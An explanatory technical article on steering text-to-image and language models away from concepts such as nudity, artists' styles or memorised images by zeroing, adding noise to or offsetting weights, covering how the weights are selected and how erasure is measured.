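# Steering a generative model away from a concept by zeroing, adding noise to or offsetting its weights

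## What does it mean to steer a model by changing its weights?

A generative model is a program trained on a very large number of examples to produce text, images or other data. What it learned is stored in its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine what it computes. Steering a model by weight editing means changing some of those numbers directly after training, so that the model stops producing one particular thing but still produces everything else. The editor can set chosen weights to zero, add random noise to them, or shift them by an amount calculated beforehand. Researchers have mostly done this to text-to-image models, usually to stop them drawing nudity, a recognisable person or a particular painter's style. Fewer studies cover language models and robot policies, the networks that turn camera images and instructions into movements.

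The target concept is the one the editor wants to steer the model away from. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, a survey by Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025), uses "concept" for any meaningful unit that an image model can generate, such as the Eiffel Tower, Van Gogh's style, violence or freedom. In a language model or a robot, a concept may be a skill or a behaviour. Some edits also specify a replacement concept, which the model should produce when a prompt asks for the target, such as an ordinary painting instead of a Van Gogh. Preserved concepts are those the editor wants to leave unchanged, and any change to them or to the general quality of the output is a side effect.

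All of this assumes that concepts are at least partly separate inside the model, as Xie and colleagues state explicitly. If Van Gogh's style used exactly the same weights as every other style of painting, no edit could remove it without affecting the others.

### Layers, prompts and pictures

The basic component of these models is the linear layer, which takes a list of numbers x and computes each output as a weighted sum of them. With the weights arranged in a matrix W, one row per output, the layer computes Wx, usually plus a constant called the bias. An output rises steeply with an input whose weight is large and positive, and does not depend on an input whose weight is zero.

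A feed-forward layer is two linear layers with a non-linear function between them. *ConceptPrune* (Chavhan, Li and Hospedales, 2024) writes it as h = σ(W₁z) and z′ = W₂h. The first matrix turns the input z into a list of intermediate values, the function σ dampens some of these and lets others through, and the second matrix combines the results. Without σ, the two matrices would multiply into one, so the pair could do no more than a single linear layer. Stable Diffusion 1.5, the openly available image model edited in the paper, has 16 feed-forward layers.

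Activations are the numbers that pass from layer to layer. The model computes them again for every input, while the weights stay the same.

A language model uses such layers to predict the next word. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A sampling program picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. An edit to the weights therefore acts at every token, making some continuations more likely and others less likely.

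A diffusion model makes pictures by removing noise. In training, a program adds random noise to real images and the model learns to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise, uses the model to predict the noise in it, subtracts part of that prediction, and repeats. Chavhan and colleagues used 50 rounds. Kim and Qi (2025) divide Stable Diffusion into three parts in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. A text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers called embeddings. A denoising network, the U-Net, then predicts the noise in a compressed version of the image, and an autoencoder expands the denoised result into a full picture.

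At each round the model predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without, and the sampler multiplies the difference between the two predictions by a factor α greater than 1. If an edit changes only the prediction made with the prompt, that round's combined prediction therefore changes α times as much.

The prompt influences the image through cross-attention, which Lu (2026) explains in the textbook *Generative Models*. One linear layer turns each position in the image into a list of numbers called a query. Two others turn each token of the prompt into a key and a value, which are also lists of numbers. To score a token for a given position, the model multiplies the position's query by the token's key term by term, adds up the products, and divides by the square root of the query's length. A function called softmax then converts the scores into positive shares that add up to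 1. For two tokens with scores of 2 and 0, the shares are about 0.88 and 0.12. The position receives the sum of the tokens' values, each multiplied by that token's share. Different parts of the image, such as the sky and a dog, can therefore draw on different words of the prompt.

Linear layers compute the keys and values from the text embedding. Changing the key matrix changes where in the picture a word has influence, and changing the value matrix changes what the word contributes there. Both matrices also process every other word in every other prompt, so a careless change can affect images unrelated to the word being edited.

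Newer image models have no such convenient place to edit. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes the move from the U-Net to networks that join text and image into a single sequence, in which every element can draw on every other. According to *What Concepts Lie Within?* (2026), one block of the resulting attention table links image positions to prompt tokens, as cross-attention did before. But in that paper's formulation, words and image patches share the same key matrix, so an edit aimed at a word also changes how parts of the picture relate to one another. *EraseAnything++* (2026) reports that well-known erasure methods built for Stable Diffusion only partially remove target concepts from Flux, one of these newer models. Much of the evidence on weight editing comes from Stable Diffusion, so it may not fully apply to newer models.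 The algebra of a single linear layer is the same in any network, but the right layer to edit may be different.

### Weight edits and their neighbours

Further training, or fine-tuning, also changes a model's weights, but nobody works out the final values in advance. A program repeatedly measures the model's error on examples and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Kim and Qi list the drawbacks as computing time, overfitting and unintended damage to the model's other abilities. A direct edit computes the change and applies it once. Task vectors combine the two approaches. Someone fine-tunes a copy of a model, subtracts the original weights from the copy's, and keeps the difference, the task vector, to add or subtract later. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) classes the subtraction of a task vector as arithmetic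 on weights, which seems right because the edit itself involves no training, even though training produced the vector.

Prompt filters block or rewrite requests before they reach the model, and leave the model itself unchanged. They help, but *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) calls them brittle because a reworded or adversarial prompt can get past them. Xie and colleagues point out a similar weakness in filters on finished images.

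The most similar method is activation steering, which changes the model's internal signals while it runs and leaves the stored weights alone. The usual steering vector s, as described in *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026), is the average activation at some layer over inputs that contain the concept, minus the average over inputs that do not. During generation, a program adds some multiple of s to the activation h, or removes whatever part of h points along s. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuning to reshaping a landscape, prompting to moving the starting point, and steering to deflecting the path across it.

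Steering is easy to undo, because switching off the extra step brings the original model back. *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning* (2026), which proposes a steering method, counts this in its favour and calls such methods lightweight. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) argues the other side. It tested three methods that intervene at run time on SDXL-Turbo, an image model, and found that they lengthened generation by between 14.4 and 125.8 per cent, a cost that recurs with every picture, whereas a weight edit costs something once and nothing afterwards. In a model that anyone can download, a user can also simply leave the extra step out. The two positions are less opposed than they look. Being reversible is an advantage to a developer who wants to experiment and a defect to one who wants the concept to stay gone. (A weight edit is reversible as well,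 for whoever kept a copy of the old weights.)

Changing weights and steering activations overlap. Suppose a layer computes Wx and a steering step then removes the part of the result that points along s, a vector of length 1. This leaves Wx − ssᵀWx, which is what the layer would compute if its weight matrix were W − ssᵀW. Gaintseva and colleagues note that such steps can be built into the weights without adding computation at run time. A weight edit can also turn out to be a form of activation steering. *Edits Without Abilities* (2026) describes one such edit, which Takehi and colleagues obtained by having a general-purpose language model rewrite the weights of a small one, Qwen3.5-0.8B, by reasoning about them. The edit raised the small model's score on a mathematics test. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, work out when small changes to weights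 and to activations match.

### One formula for three edits

Every edit to a linear layer fits the form

W′ = W + D

where W holds the old weights, W′ the new ones and D the change. The layer's output goes from Wx to Wx + Dx, so the edit shifts the output by Dx. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, use the same form for language models, with a multiplier in front of D that sets the edit strength. In their scheme a steering vector is a change to the bias instead. That brings out a real difference: a fixed steering vector shifts the output by the same amount whatever the input, while Dx depends on x and can be zero for some inputs. The price is size. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, a steering vector has 1,000 numbers and D has a million.

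In practice, D is zero for almost every weight. The mask is the list of weights that an edit may change, and finding a good mask is a separate problem.

**Zeroing** (also called pruning or weight ablation) sets D = −W on the mask. The layer's output loses exactly the terms that the masked weights supplied and keeps what the other weights contributed, so the editor can't choose what replaces the removed terms. Edit strength here means the share of weights zeroed, which can be tiny. Chavhan and colleagues removed concepts from Stable Diffusion by zeroing about 0.12 per cent of its weights.

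**Additive noise** makes each masked entry of D an independent random number with mean zero and standard deviation s. Each output then shifts by D₁x₁ + D₂x₂ + …, a sum of independent random terms. Their variances add up to s²(x₁² + x₂² + …), so the shift has a standard deviation of s times the length of x. (If the mask covers only part of a row, only the inputs that meet masked weights count towards the length.) The shift averages zero, and its spread depends on the input's length but not on what the input represents, so the noise has no preferred direction. Additive noise also keeps the old weights, whereas replacement noise, where D = −W + R on the mask and R is random, zeroes the masked weights and then adds noise.

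**An offset** sets D = aB, where B is a fixed matrix chosen by the editor and a is the edit strength. Of the three methods, only an offset lets the editor choose what replaces the concept. Let t be the layer's input for the target concept and r its input for the replacement. If D satisfies Dt = W(r − t), then W′t = Wr, so the layer responds to the target as it used to respond to the replacement. Kim and Qi describe a family of edits that solve a least-squares version of this equation. Other offsets, such as subtracting a task vector, push the model away from a behaviour without specifying a replacement.

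Research on combining models partly explains how large D can get before the model breaks. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that models fine-tuned from the same starting weights tend to stay inside one broad region of low error, so averages of their weights still work. The paper's bound on the extra error from averaging two such models grows with the square of the distance between them. A modest offset could therefore plausibly leave a model usable, but there is much less reason to expect this of a large change, or of one in a direction that no training run took.

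Xu and colleagues measured how steering strength affects two language models, with 7 and 9 billion weights. They tracked each model's tendency towards a concept and its ability to produce a coherent answer to the task. The tendency grew roughly in a straight line at first, then levelled off. Coherence was highest near zero strength and fell as the edit grew in either direction. Weight changes and steering vectors produced similarly shaped curves. Xu and colleagues propose that strong edits push activations outside the region they occupied during training. This explanation fits the curves well, but they started by assuming it.

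### Three weights, worked through

A small example is a single output with three weights, w = (0.8, −0.5, 0.3). If the target concept produces the input (2, 0, 1), the output is 0.8 × 2 − 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.9. An unrelated input, (0, 2, 1), gives −0.7. A third input, (1, 2, 0), overlaps with the target because both use the first slot, and it gives −0.2. Suppose the replacement concept gives −0.5.

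| Input | Before the edit | First weight set to zero | Offset of −1.2 on the first weight | Noise with s = 0.1 on all three weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target (2, 0, 1) | 1.9 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 1.9, give or take 0.22 |
| Unrelated (0, 2, 1) | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7, give or take 0.22 |
| Overlapping (1, 2, 0) | −0.2 | −1.0 | −1.4 | −0.2, give or take 0.22 |

Zeroing the first weight lowers the target's output by 1.6, leaving the 0.3 that the third weight contributes. The offset does better because its size was calculated to bring the output from 1.9 down to −0.5. That is a drop of 2.4, and the first input is 2, so the first weight had to fall by 1.2.

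The unrelated input has a zero in the first slot, so neither edit changes its output. The overlapping input has a 1 there, half of the target's 2, so its output moves half as much, by 0.8 under zeroing and 1.2 under the offset. Any change to the first weight alone has this side effect. Changing the third weight instead shifts the side effect to the unrelated input. An offset of −2.4 on that weight also brings the target to −0.5 and leaves the overlapping input unchanged, but it lowers the unrelated one from −0.7 to −3.1.

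Adjusting all three weights resolves the conflict. The offset (−0.8, 0.4, −0.8) sends the target to −0.5 and leaves the other two outputs unchanged. But three weights can satisfy only three independent constraints, and the output for a fourth input such as (0, 0, 1) would shift by −0.8. A text embedding in a real image model typically has 768 or 1,024 numbers, according to Lu, but people could type far more prompts than that.

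In the noise column, all three outputs shift by about 0.22 in one direction or the other, because all three inputs have the same length, √5 or about 2.24. For a typical shift to be as large as the target's 1.9, s would have to be about 0.85, and the unrelated output would then typically shift by 1.9 as well. If the mask restricts the noise to the first weight, the typical shifts at s = 0.1 become 0.2, 0 and 0.1, so any selectivity comes from the mask.

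A real network stacks many such layers with non-linear functions between them, and these can hide an edit's effect or magnify it. The simplest non-linear function keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The overlapping input went from −0.2 to −1.0 under zeroing, but both become 0, so the side effect would not reach the next layer. Another input might go from −0.1 to 0.1 and switch on a signal that was off before. Stable Diffusion also runs the whole network again at every denoising round, on a picture that the edit has already altered. The example explains what happens in one layer but does not predict the final picture, so researchers have to generate images with the edited model to see its effect.

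## How are the weights that carry a concept found?

Stable Diffusion has hundreds of millions of weights, and no label shows which ones matter for Van Gogh's style. Researchers therefore score each weight by its estimated contribution to the target concept and build the mask from the highest-scoring weights. Most also compare the target with something else, since a weight that matters for a cat in Van Gogh's style may matter just as much for any other cat.

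### ConceptPrune's selection, step by step

ConceptPrune, the zeroing method that Chavhan and colleagues built for Stable Diffusion 1.5, searches only W₂, the second matrix in each feed-forward layer. They chose W₂ by trial. Zeroing weights there cut nudity by 94 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for the first matrix, 46 per cent for the value matrices of cross-attention and 9 per cent for the text encoder, though the value matrices worked better for removing Salvador Dalí's style. Zeroing the key matrices distorted objects and textures so visibly that the team left those results out.

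The selection starts from pairs of prompts, one with the concept and a reference without it. For Van Gogh, each pair names one of 20 everyday things, such as "a cat in the style of Van Gogh" and "a cat". For nudity, the reference drops the word "naked". For an object such as a parachute, the reference keeps only the scene, so "a parachute in a garden" is paired with "a garden". The model starts from the same random noise for both prompts, so only the wording differs.

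The model then runs on every prompt while a program records h, the list of intermediate values that enters W₂. For a given denoising step, the program stacks these lists into a table with one row for each image position in each prompt and one column for each intermediate value. The signal strength aⱼ is the length of column j, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The score of the weight in row i and column j is

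S[i,j] = |W₂[i,j]| × aⱼ

Output i of the layer is a sum of terms W₂[i,j]hⱼ, so the score estimates how large this weight's term tends to be. Chavhan and colleagues took the score from Wanda, a method that shrinks language models by zeroing the lowest-scoring weights. ConceptPrune instead zeroes the highest-scoring weights.

The program computes the scores twice, as S\* with the target prompts and as S with the reference prompts. At denoising step t, the mask is

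Mₜ[i,j] = 1 if S\*[i,j] is in the top k per cent of row i and S\*[i,j] > S[i,j], and 0 otherwise.

Ranking within rows means that no output can lose more than k per cent of its weights at any one step. The final mask M contains every weight selected in at least one of the first few steps, and the edited matrix is

W₂′ = W₂ ⊙ (1 − M)

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. For painting styles and objects, k was 2 and the union ran over the first 10 of 50 steps. Nudity needed a k of 1 and 9 steps, and switching the gender of the people in a picture took a k of 5 and 20 steps.

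The mask depends on these settings as well as on the scores, and Chavhan and colleagues chose the settings by looking at results. They varied k and weighed how well each value removed the concept against how well it preserved other images. They also varied the number of steps from 1 to 15 and inspected the pictures. Too few steps left the concept in place, and more than ten damaged the image.

The mask contains roughly 0.12 per cent of the model's weights, which is less than 3 per cent of the feed-forward weights searched. Chavhan and colleagues take this as a sign that a concept occupies a very small part of the network. But the share is small partly because k limits it. Ten steps at 2 per cent each could still have selected up to 20 per cent of the weights searched, so either the steps must mostly pick the same weights, or the comparison with the reference must reject most of the candidates.

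### The selection on three weights

Suppose one row of W₂ has three weights and k is set so that the top two stay in the running.

| Weight | Size | Signal for target | Signal for reference | Score for target | Score for reference | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | No, it scores no higher for the target |
| Second | 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Third | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | No, it is outside the top two |

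The first weight is the largest and contributes a lot when the prompt asks for a Van Gogh cat, but it contributes just as much when the prompt asks for a plain cat. The second is the smallest of the three, but it is included in the mask because the signal entering it is five times as strong when the prompt mentions Van Gogh.

The same weight size appears on both sides of S\* > S and cancels, so the condition compares only the two signal strengths, and an intermediate value passes or fails for every row at once. Any margin is enough to pass. If the first weight's reference signal had been 3.9 instead of 4, its scores would have been 2.0 and 1.95 and the mask would have included it, although zeroing it would remove nearly as much signal for plain cats as for cats in Van Gogh's style. The mask can also miss a weight whose signal is much stronger for the target. If the third weight's target signal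 had been 3, three times its reference signal, its score would have been 1.2, still outside the top two.

Taking absolute values also discards the signs, so two large terms that cancel each other out in the sum both get high scores.

*Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located* (2024) applies the same score to the same layer to find weights behind memorised images, which are training pictures that a model reproduces almost exactly.

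### Gradients

A gradient is the rate at which an error changes when a weight changes slightly. *SalUn* (2023) builds its mask from gradients:

M[j] = 1 if |∂L/∂wⱼ| ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

where L is the model's error on examples of the target concept and τ is a threshold. In a diffusion model, L measures the error in the predicted noise. To remove nudity, SalUn's developers generated 800 pictures of nude people as the target and 800 of clothed people as the material to preserve. The method then trains the weights in the mask and freezes the rest. An editor could just as well zero those weights or add an offset to them.

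Gradients are similar to ConceptPrune's score. In a linear layer with a single input, the gradient for weight j is the incoming signal hⱼ multiplied by the error's sensitivity to the layer's output. The gradient therefore uses the same signal as the score, but it also includes the effect of the rest of the network and leaves out the size of the weight. In the example, the target's gradients along the row would be in the proportion 4 : 10 : 1.

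A gradient takes the rest of the network into account, which helps because a large term can have no effect on the picture if later layers don't use it. But a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, so it can misjudge what happens when a weight goes from 0.5 to zero. Scissorhands, another erasure method, uses connection sensitivity, which multiplies the gradient by the weight to roughly estimate the effect of removing that weight. In the example, this gives the proportions 2.0 : 2.0 : 0.4 again.

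SalUn's mask usually covers half of the weights. In one image-generation test, a mask covering only 10 per cent failed to make the model forget the class. Half a network is hard to call a location, and the contrast with ConceptPrune's 0.12 per cent shows that researchers speak loosely when they say a concept "sits" somewhere.

Two methods from 2026 build on this mask. The first, TRuST, comes from *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (Mansi, Kori and colleagues, 2026). Mansi and colleagues object that an error in predicted noise has no direct connection with the concept, so TRuST instead uses the gradient of the CLIP score, a separate network's rating of how well a picture matches its prompt. It searches the query, key and value matrices of cross-attention and selects weights whose gradient is more than two standard deviations above the mean. It also recomputes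 the mask after every training step, because Mansi and colleagues found that the set of high-gradient weights kept changing during training. When they recomputed SalUn's mask after every step too, SalUn needed 900 steps instead of 1,300 but took six hours instead of two. Keeping the mask fixed matters less for a direct edit, which changes the weights only once, before they have moved from the values they had when they were measured.

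The second method adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to the weights. In *SPARE* (Mola, Pereira and colleagues, 2026), the layer computes Wx + ((BA) ⊙ M)x, where the gradient mask M restricts the change to the selected weights. The main benchmark run used no mask. A smaller run with a 50 per cent mask removed objects slightly less well (95.2 per cent against 98.6), but the mask may not be the cause, because that run also trained for a third as many steps and covered fewer concepts. Mola and colleagues expect a mask to matter most when the editor has no suitable examples of what to preserve. When there are plenty of such examples, they think training on them is enough to protect the rest of the model.

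### Checking one neuron at a time

A high score predicts that a weight matters, and switching the weight off tests that prediction. Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *Finding NeMo* for memorised images in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They switched off neurons, which they defined as the individual outputs of the value matrices in cross-attention. Switching off one of these neurons has the same effect as zeroing its row of weights.

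NeMo first measures how active each neuron normally is, using prompts whose pictures the model has not memorised. For a memorised prompt it then computes

z = (a − μ) / σ

where a is the neuron's activation on that prompt, and μ and σ are its normal mean and standard deviation. It switches off every neuron with a z beyond 5 in either direction and tests whether the copying has stopped. If not, it lowers the threshold by 0.25, adds the next most active neuron in each layer, and tries again.

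This selects many candidates, some of them unnecessary, so a second stage switches them back on, first a layer at a time and then one by one. If the copying does not return, NeMo drops the candidate. For exact copies, the second stage cut the median number of neurons from 26.5 to 4, and for 28 of the prompts, disabling a single neuron was enough to prevent copying.

Switching off the neurons on the final list is enough to block the copying, but the list can leave out other neurons that take part. Suppose copying requires two neurons together. With both off, switching the first back on doesn't restore the copying, so NeMo drops it from the list and keeps the second. If NeMo had started with the second, it would have kept the first.

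NeMo depends on a quick automatic test. A memorised prompt gives nearly the same picture from any starting noise, so NeMo can compare the model's first noise predictions across several starts without finishing an image. A painting style doesn't have this property, so an editor would have to generate pictures and classify them. Hintersdorf and colleagues leave concepts such as violence and nudity to future work. *Finding DoRI* (2025) applied both selection methods to memorised prompts. ConceptPrune's score gave one mask shared across the prompts, while NeMo gave a separate list for each prompt, so the two methods may select different weights.

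### Importance relative to everything else

ConceptPrune's reference prompts cover only a small part of what the model can do. Selective pruning, a method for language models, uses a broader comparison. It measures a neuron's importance on text that calls for the unwanted skill, such as computer code, and divides it by the neuron's importance on general text. Importance can be the average size of the neuron's activation. If the reference scores in the example stand in for importance on general text, the ratios are 1, 5 and 1, so the second weight again ranks first. The ratio also reflects how far the target score exceeds the other score, which ConceptPrune's comparison ignores. A weight that scores 2.0 for the target and 1.95 for everything else gets a ratio of only 1.03. However, a neuron that barely activates on either kind of text can still have a high ratio, and removing it would achieve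 little.

Another way is to subtract one mask from another: rank the weights on target prompts, rank them again on a broad set of ordinary prompts, and drop from the first list any weight near the top of the second. This protects the parts of an image model that every picture relies on. But if the concept relies on them too, the subtraction leaves out the weights that would have had the most effect if edited.

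| Method | What it needs | How much it selects |
|---|---|---|
| ConceptPrune | Paired prompts, with no gradients and no training images | About 0.12 per cent of the model |
| SalUn | Images of the target, gradients, and images to preserve during training | Usually half of the weights |
| TRuST | A target prompt, gradients through the CLIP score, and a few hundred images to preserve | 15 weights at the usual threshold in one test |
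| NeMo | Memorised and ordinary prompts, and an automatic test for copying | A median of 4 neurons for exact copies |
| Selective pruning | Text for the unwanted skill and general text | Whatever share the editor sets |
| Subtracting masks | Target prompts and a broad set of ordinary ones | Whatever remains after the subtraction |

### Does it matter which weights are chosen?

Most of these procedures assume that a concept is stored in few enough weights for a small mask to cover them. Mansi and colleagues tested this by switching off the neurons they had found for a concept, without any training. Switching off 23 "Van Gogh" neurons removed the style but also made unrelated images worse, and the model still generated dogs after 14 "Dog" neurons were switched off. They conclude that information about dogs is spread across the network. That may be right, but 14 neurons is a very small number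 compared with the 0.12 per cent of the model that ConceptPrune zeroes, and their score may also have missed the neurons that mattered most.

Ranking weights by a score always produces a top 2 per cent, whether or not the concept is concentrated in those weights. Removing the concept by editing them therefore doesn't prove that the score identified the right weights, because changing any others in the same layers might have worked too. This can be tested by repeating the edit on the same number of randomly chosen weights from those layers. If that removes the concept equally well, the ranking was no better than random selection.

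A random mask with the same number of weights may still be too easy a test for ConceptPrune. ConceptPrune's mask contains the largest terms in each row, so the random mask would remove much less signal and could fail to remove the concept for that reason alone. A fairer control would also match the total score. Chavhan and colleagues came close to this with a reverse selection, zeroing high-scoring weights that scored lower for the target than for the reference. In their example pictures, Van Gogh's style survived and the object did not. This is encouraging, but the evidence is only a few pictures, and their numerical comparisons were with other erasure methods and other layers.

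Hintersdorf and colleagues did run the random comparison. On a scale where higher means a closer copy of the training image, exact copies scored 0.83 before any edit, 0.80 with random neurons from the same layers switched off, and 0.09 with the neurons NeMo found switched off. Some of this gap arises because NeMo keeps searching until the copying stops, but location clearly matters here, since switching off four neurons could not have stopped the copying if the memory had been spread evenly. A single memorised picture is probably also much easier to locate than a style or an object that appears in thousands of pictures.

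The same comparison gave the opposite result for gradient masks. In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) made image classifiers forget one class at a time, training them with SalUn's mask, a random mask of equal size, or no mask. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, all three versions stopped naming the class altogether. The researchers then tried to recover the class from the networks' internal activations, using five example pictures, and succeeded for 93.2 per cent of test images with SalUn's mask, 93.9 per cent with the random mask and 93.6 per cent with no mask. The figure was 41.5 per cent for a network trained from scratch without the class.

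The overlap between masks helps to explain this. Two random masks that each cover half the weights share about a third of the weights that appear in either. By the same measure, SalUn masks for two different classes shared 40 per cent, and a class's mask overlapped just as much with one computed from the data to be preserved. This suggests that the weights with high scores were mostly those with large gradients for any picture.

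Habbati and colleagues tested classifiers rather than diffusion models, and their main test used masks covering half the weights. Training can probably achieve its goal by changing almost any half of a network's weights. Masks covering 10 to 70 per cent gave similar results on CIFAR-10, but they tried those on only three classes. Zeroing involves no training that could compensate for a badly chosen mask, so random selection could do much worse there. The result is a good reason to doubt that SalUn's mask does what its inventors intended, and a weaker reason to doubt ConceptPrune's.

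A more direct check is to put the knowledge in known places and see whether a method finds it. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained language models on the personal details of invented people. They set aside some of the weights for this, and the data about each group of people could change only its own randomly chosen 5 per cent of them. They then ran three existing removal methods and measured how well the size and direction of the changes picked out the right weights, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method scored 0.515 on email addresses in the smaller model, which has about a billion weights. A simple training method that was given the location scored 0.915, and it removed the addresses and did little other damage.

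So knowing the right weights seems to help, but current methods for language models mostly fail to find them. Boglioni and colleagues cite Hase and colleagues and Lee and colleagues, who found that whether an edit targets the places a localisation method identifies does not explain whether it succeeds. The test is hard, however, because it scatters a fact over random weights, which ordinary training does not do, and a method that looks for whole layers or modules has little chance of finding such a pattern. A score might do better where training leaves some structure.

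## How is the effect of a weight edit measured?

Researchers measure the effect of an edit by generating many outputs with the edited model and scoring them. A full test measures how often the target concept still appears when the model is prompted for it, what appears in its place, and what else has changed. Many studies don't check what replaces the concept.

### How often the target still appears

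For objects, researchers usually count with an image classifier. The standard test uses ten classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, including churches, parachutes and golf balls. Chavhan and colleagues generated 500 pictures per class and had ResNet-50, a network trained on ImageNet, choose the most likely category for each. Kim and Qi write the score as

target score = (1/N) × Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = target]

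where N is the number of pictures, f(xᵢ) is the classifier's label for picture i, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The names for this score are confusing. Kim and Qi call it the erasure success rate, although a lower value means a more successful edit. Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, report the share of pictures that do not get the target's label, and call it unlearning accuracy. So 5 per cent in one paper can mean the same as 95 per cent in another.

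The count is only as accurate as the classifier. In *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested common measurement tools on Stable Diffusion images, some generated from prompts that named the target and some from prompts that did not.

| Instrument | Target | Share of target pictures found | Share of detections that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
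| ResNet-50 | Parachute | 70.2% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Church | 75.8% | 100% |
| NudeNet, which looks for exposed body parts | Nudity | 56.9% | 99.6% |
| Q16, which labels pictures safe or harmful | Nudity | 5.8% | 88.4% |
| CLIP, choosing between two prompts | Parachute | 99.0% | 98.1% |
| CLIP, choosing between two prompts | Church | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| CLIP, choosing between two prompts | Van Gogh's style | 78.8% | 94.4% |
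| CLIP, choosing between two prompts | Nudity | 99.4% | 69.5% |

ResNet-50 hardly ever detected an object that was absent, but it missed 24 to 30 per cent of those that should have been there. If it misses 30 per cent of parachutes at random, a measured score of 7 per cent means that about 10 per cent of the pictures contain one. Some of the misses may occur because Stable Diffusion doesn't always draw what a prompt asks for. But ResNet-50 also missed 26 per cent of the churches in real photographs, so the classifier clearly causes some of the misses too.

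Other classifiers do better. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) reports that its own, which uses CLIP to choose among 65 concepts, found 97 per cent of the targets in 500 labelled pictures and wrongly reported a target in 0.55 per cent of cases. The paper argues that classifier error can't favour one editing method over another, because all are tested with the same classifier. That holds only if the error is constant across methods, which the 500 pictures can't show because they came from the unedited model. An edit that leaves churches smeared or oddly coloured may cause more misses than one that leaves them crisp. *TILDE* (2026) warns that a classifier can fail on a picture whose content a person recognises easily.

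The usual test for nudity is I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that cover several kinds of inappropriate content. Unedited Stable Diffusion produced detectable nudity for only 796 of them, about 17 per cent, so Chavhan and colleagues report the percentage reduction from that number. NudeNet's misses matter less here than the table suggests, because if it finds 57 per cent of nude pictures both before and after the edit, that rate cancels out of the ratio. But the rate would change if the edited model drew blurred or half-covered bodies, which are harder to detect.

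The removal of painting styles is even harder to measure. UnlearnCanvas, a popular benchmark for removing styles and objects, comes with a style classifier trained on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Kumar and colleagues found that this classifier recognised the intended style in 2.1 per cent of pictures from unedited Flux, which gives the model an unlearning accuracy of about 98 per cent.

They switched to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, and checked it against two people on 100 images. The raters agreed on 89, and LLaVA matched them on 84 of those. This is encouraging, but the counts for each style show that both raters saw the intended style in all 89. The check therefore measured how often LLaVA misses a style, but not how often it reports one that isn't there. According to *Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025), such models have become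 standard judges in this field, so their false alarms should be measured too.

CLIP similarity gives a graded score. CLIP turns the picture into a list of numbers u and the prompt into a list v of the same length, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the lists' term-by-term products, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. Papers usually multiply the result by 100. They treat a lower similarity to the target's name, or to a prompt containing it, as a sign of better removal, although a picture with no trace of Van Gogh can still match most of the words in "a cat in the style of Van Gogh". Liu and colleagues compared pictures made with and without the target words, for nudity and for Van Gogh's style, and the similarity scores overlapped too much to reliably separate the two groups.

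CLIP similarity and classifiers can also rank the same edits differently. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) compared seven edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. One version, trained to make the target less likely, had the highest CLIP similarity to the target (24.3), the worst score of the seven. Yet the classifier found the target in only 0.6 per cent of its pictures, the second-best result. A replacement that resembles the target would explain the difference, because resemblance raises CLIP similarity even when the classifier does not detect the target.

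A score can also be misleading if it relies on the same network as the edit, because an edit trained against one classifier may exploit that classifier's quirks. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) therefore trains its object edits with Inception-V3 and scores them with ResNet-50. *Erasing with Precision* (2025) avoids scoring pictures with the CLIP text encoder that Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses to encode prompts.

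Researchers test for copies of memorised training images with SSCD, a network that turns pictures into lists of features suited to detecting copies. *Finding DoRI* counts a generated picture as a copy if the cosine similarity between its features and those of the training image exceeds 0.7. Before any edit, similarity averaged 0.90 for memorised prompts and 0.17 for other prompts, so the threshold lies between two widely separated averages. The paper counts an image as still memorised if any of ten starting noises gives a copy. This rule is strict, because a model that copies in 5 per cent of attempts has a 40 per cent chance of doing so at least once in ten. It also detects occasional copying that is not apparent from the average similarity. After NeMo's edit the mean was only 0.33, but the model still reproduced 20 per cent of the images at least once. SSCD does not work well for partial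 copies, such as a repeated background, so a low score is weak evidence that a picture contains none.

For a language model, the target score is usually its score on a task, such as the share of programming problems it solves after an edit meant to remove coding ability. For a robot, the target score is the share of attempts in which it completes the task.

### What appears in its place

After an edit that cuts the church score from 90 per cent to 5, the model may draw barns, as the editor intended, or a landscape with nothing in it, or a grey blur. All of these count as "no church". Liu and colleagues list the possible outcomes: the same scene with only the target gone, whatever the model draws when the target words are left out, an unrelated subject, or a blank placeholder such as a black image. They consider only the first fully satisfactory, because it alone keeps everything else in the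 picture.

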